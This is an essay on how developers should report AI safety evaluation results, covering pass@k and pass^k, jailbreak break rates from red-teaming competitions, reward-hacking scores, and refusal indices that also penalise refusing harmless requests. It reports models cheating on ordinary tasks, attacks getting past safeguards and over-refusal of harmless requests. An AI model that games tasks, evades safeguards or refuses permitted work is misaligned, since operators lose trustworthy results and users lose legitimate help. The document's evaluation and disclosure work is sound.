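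Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that a public score can name its statistic in a few words. It reports its results on chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break means an attack got past the model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance of a break on chemical misuse was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures are clear, but readers cannot use them to work out how often an attacker who kept trying would succeed. With 50 independent attempts at each request, the attacker's chance of success, averaged over requests, could be from 1.4% to 51% for Astra and from 5.7% to 95% for Neon, depending on how evenly the risk is spread across the requests. The ranges overlap, so readers cannot be sure that the attacker would still succeed less often against Astra.

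The tracker's reward hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Astra scored 0.8%, which could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then understate the risk of cheating for an operator whose work resembles that one scenario.

Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition of November 2026 shows that a label also has to define what counts as an attempt. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) achieved one. The average was about 1,260 messages per participant, and anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded if each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success. Some people may have sent only a few messages, and others were probably much more skilled. The 2.8%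 is useful for estimating how many harmful responses a service will produce under this kind of attack, while the 26% is more useful for estimating how many attackers will succeed.

The competition counts each message as an attempt, but the chemical and biological benchmarks include attacks that take several messages, so an attempt there can apparently be a whole conversation. A 2% break rate would therefore mean different things in the two tests.

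The Safety Index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations. Its score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Including harmless requests is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score.

A combined score is less suitable as a release threshold, because a gain on one rate can hide a loss on the other. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests counts twice as much as the compliance rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and complies with 70% of harmless ones scores 89.3%. A model that refuses 93% and complies with 85% scores 90.3%, although it fails to refuse harmful requests seven times as often. A developer could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each rate.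 Artificial Analysis says its tests simulate a motivated actor. Such a person might well try again after a refusal, so a misuse threshold based on the refusal rate should also state how many attempts it allows.

### A report that others can recalculate

The most useful figures a developer can publish are the numbers of successes and attempts on each task. From these counts, readers can calculate the mean, estimate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to the number of attempts, and see whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks. The counts do not determine the score of the best suite run, but safety claims rarely need it. In the invented exploit test, that score could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the successes were spread across runs.

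Most readers will not do these calculations, so the developer should also plot pass@k against k for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and pass^k against k for a safety-behaviour evaluation. Readers who would have chosen a different k can then find the result for it, and if the curve is flat, they can see that the choice hardly matters.

The developer should then justify its own k by describing who will make the attempts and what limits them. In the post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to describe the use their results are meant to represent. It distinguishes a single trial from users asking the same question "in hundreds of different ways" to get the answer they want.

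For example, suppose an attempt at an exploit costs $40 and the developer is worried about a misuser with $2,000, which would pay for 50 attempts. If the developer usually bans an account after ten attempts and the misuser can open three accounts, the misuser is limited to 30 attempts. The developer can then defend k = 30, and critics can dispute the budget or the number of accounts instead of whether pass@k is fair in general.

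Estimating pass@30 directly takes at least 30 attempts at each task. With only ten, the developer can use pass@10 as a lower bound, and if that exceeds the threshold, no more attempts are necessary. The developer can also estimate an upper bound, because each further attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before. In the invented exploit test, pass@9 is 78% and pass@10 is 80%, so five more attempts should add at most ten points, which puts pass@15 at no more than about 90%. At k = 30 the same calculation gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative. The estimate is also noisy with so few tasks.

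Finally, the developer should choose the deciding statistic and the number of suite runs before seeing any results. Otherwise it can choose whichever ones give the answer it wants. If a model scores above a capability threshold in 70% of its runs, a developer that runs the suite three times and reports the lowest score has a 66% chance of reporting a score below the threshold.

A complete rule for the exploit test might read: "We will add stronger safeguards if pass@10, averaged over the five tasks and estimated from ten fresh attempts at each, is at least 50%. A refusal counts as a success." For the harmful requests, it might read: "We will release the model only if pass^10, estimated in the same way, is at least 95%. Partial help counts as unsafe." The invented model would need stronger safeguards under the first rule and could not be released under the second. A weakness of the second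 test is that, with ten attempts at each of five requests, the estimate of pass^10 can only be a multiple of 20%. The 95% threshold therefore requires all 50 responses to be safe.

A rule should also specify how to treat uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the threshold for a dangerous capability is 85%, the estimate is below it but the top of the interval is above it. A cautious developer would compare the top of the interval with the threshold.

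The International Network regards preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their plans before they start working with the model, as best practice. It also recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of tasks and keeping another for the final result. Developers could choose k on the first set too. If they later learn something that makes the planned statistic look wrong, such as an easy way for misusers to check answers, they should report both the planned and revised results and explain the change.

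### Objections to fuller reporting

One objection to repeated attempts is cost. At $5 an attempt, running each of 500 tasks ten times costs $25,000 instead of $2,500 for a single attempt at each, and independent evaluators often have small budgets. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Testers who only need to know whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts can save money by stopping work on each task after its first success. If the invented model's true success rates matched its results, this would take about 24 attempts on average instead of 50. The testers could still estimate pass@k for every k up to ten if they recorded when each first success occurred, though the estimates would be noisier. They would lose most of the information about how consistently the model succeeds. Stopping early saves little in a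 refusal test of a fairly safe model, because most requests will need all ten attempts. A developer who cannot afford those attempts can still report the mean, but should not claim that the model refuses dependably.

A developer that has already made ten attempts at each request can publish the resulting counts by adding one table, so the extra work is a poor excuse for withholding them.

A report can give a single number to executives, regulators and journalists, who may need one and ignore a page of curves, as long as the label includes the statistic, such as "80% of exploits completed at least once in ten attempts". It should be the number used to decide whether the model meets the threshold, with the counts in an appendix.

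Developers will have good reasons to choose different values of k, which makes their headline numbers hard to compare. If they publish their counts for the same tasks, anyone can recalculate the scores for a common k, which largely solves this problem. For a league table, the mean is usually a better choice, since Hariri and colleagues found that rankings by pass@k are often unstable when there are few attempts.

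The most serious objection is that detailed results could help attackers. A developer that publishes the success rate of each jailbreak shows attackers which ones to use. ISED advises evaluators to withhold adversarial methods from the public but share them securely with the developer or suitable government institutions.

Pass@k and pass^k depend only on how many tasks had each number of successes, so readers do not need to know which task produced which count. For the invented refusal test, a developer could write "three requests with ten safe responses out of ten, and two with nine", which is enough to reproduce the whole curve without describing any of the requests. If the tasks come from a public benchmark, the developer should also avoid breaking the counts down into very small categories, because that could reveal the weak points.

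Attackers could still learn from the distribution whether repeated attempts are worthwhile. They could usually find this out by trying, so the added risk seems small for most tests. The risk may be too large for tests involving chemical and biological weapons, and STREAM offers a way to handle such cases. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The body could recalculate the statistic from the full counts and confirm whether the model met the threshold. The public could still read the rule but would have to trust the body about the counts.
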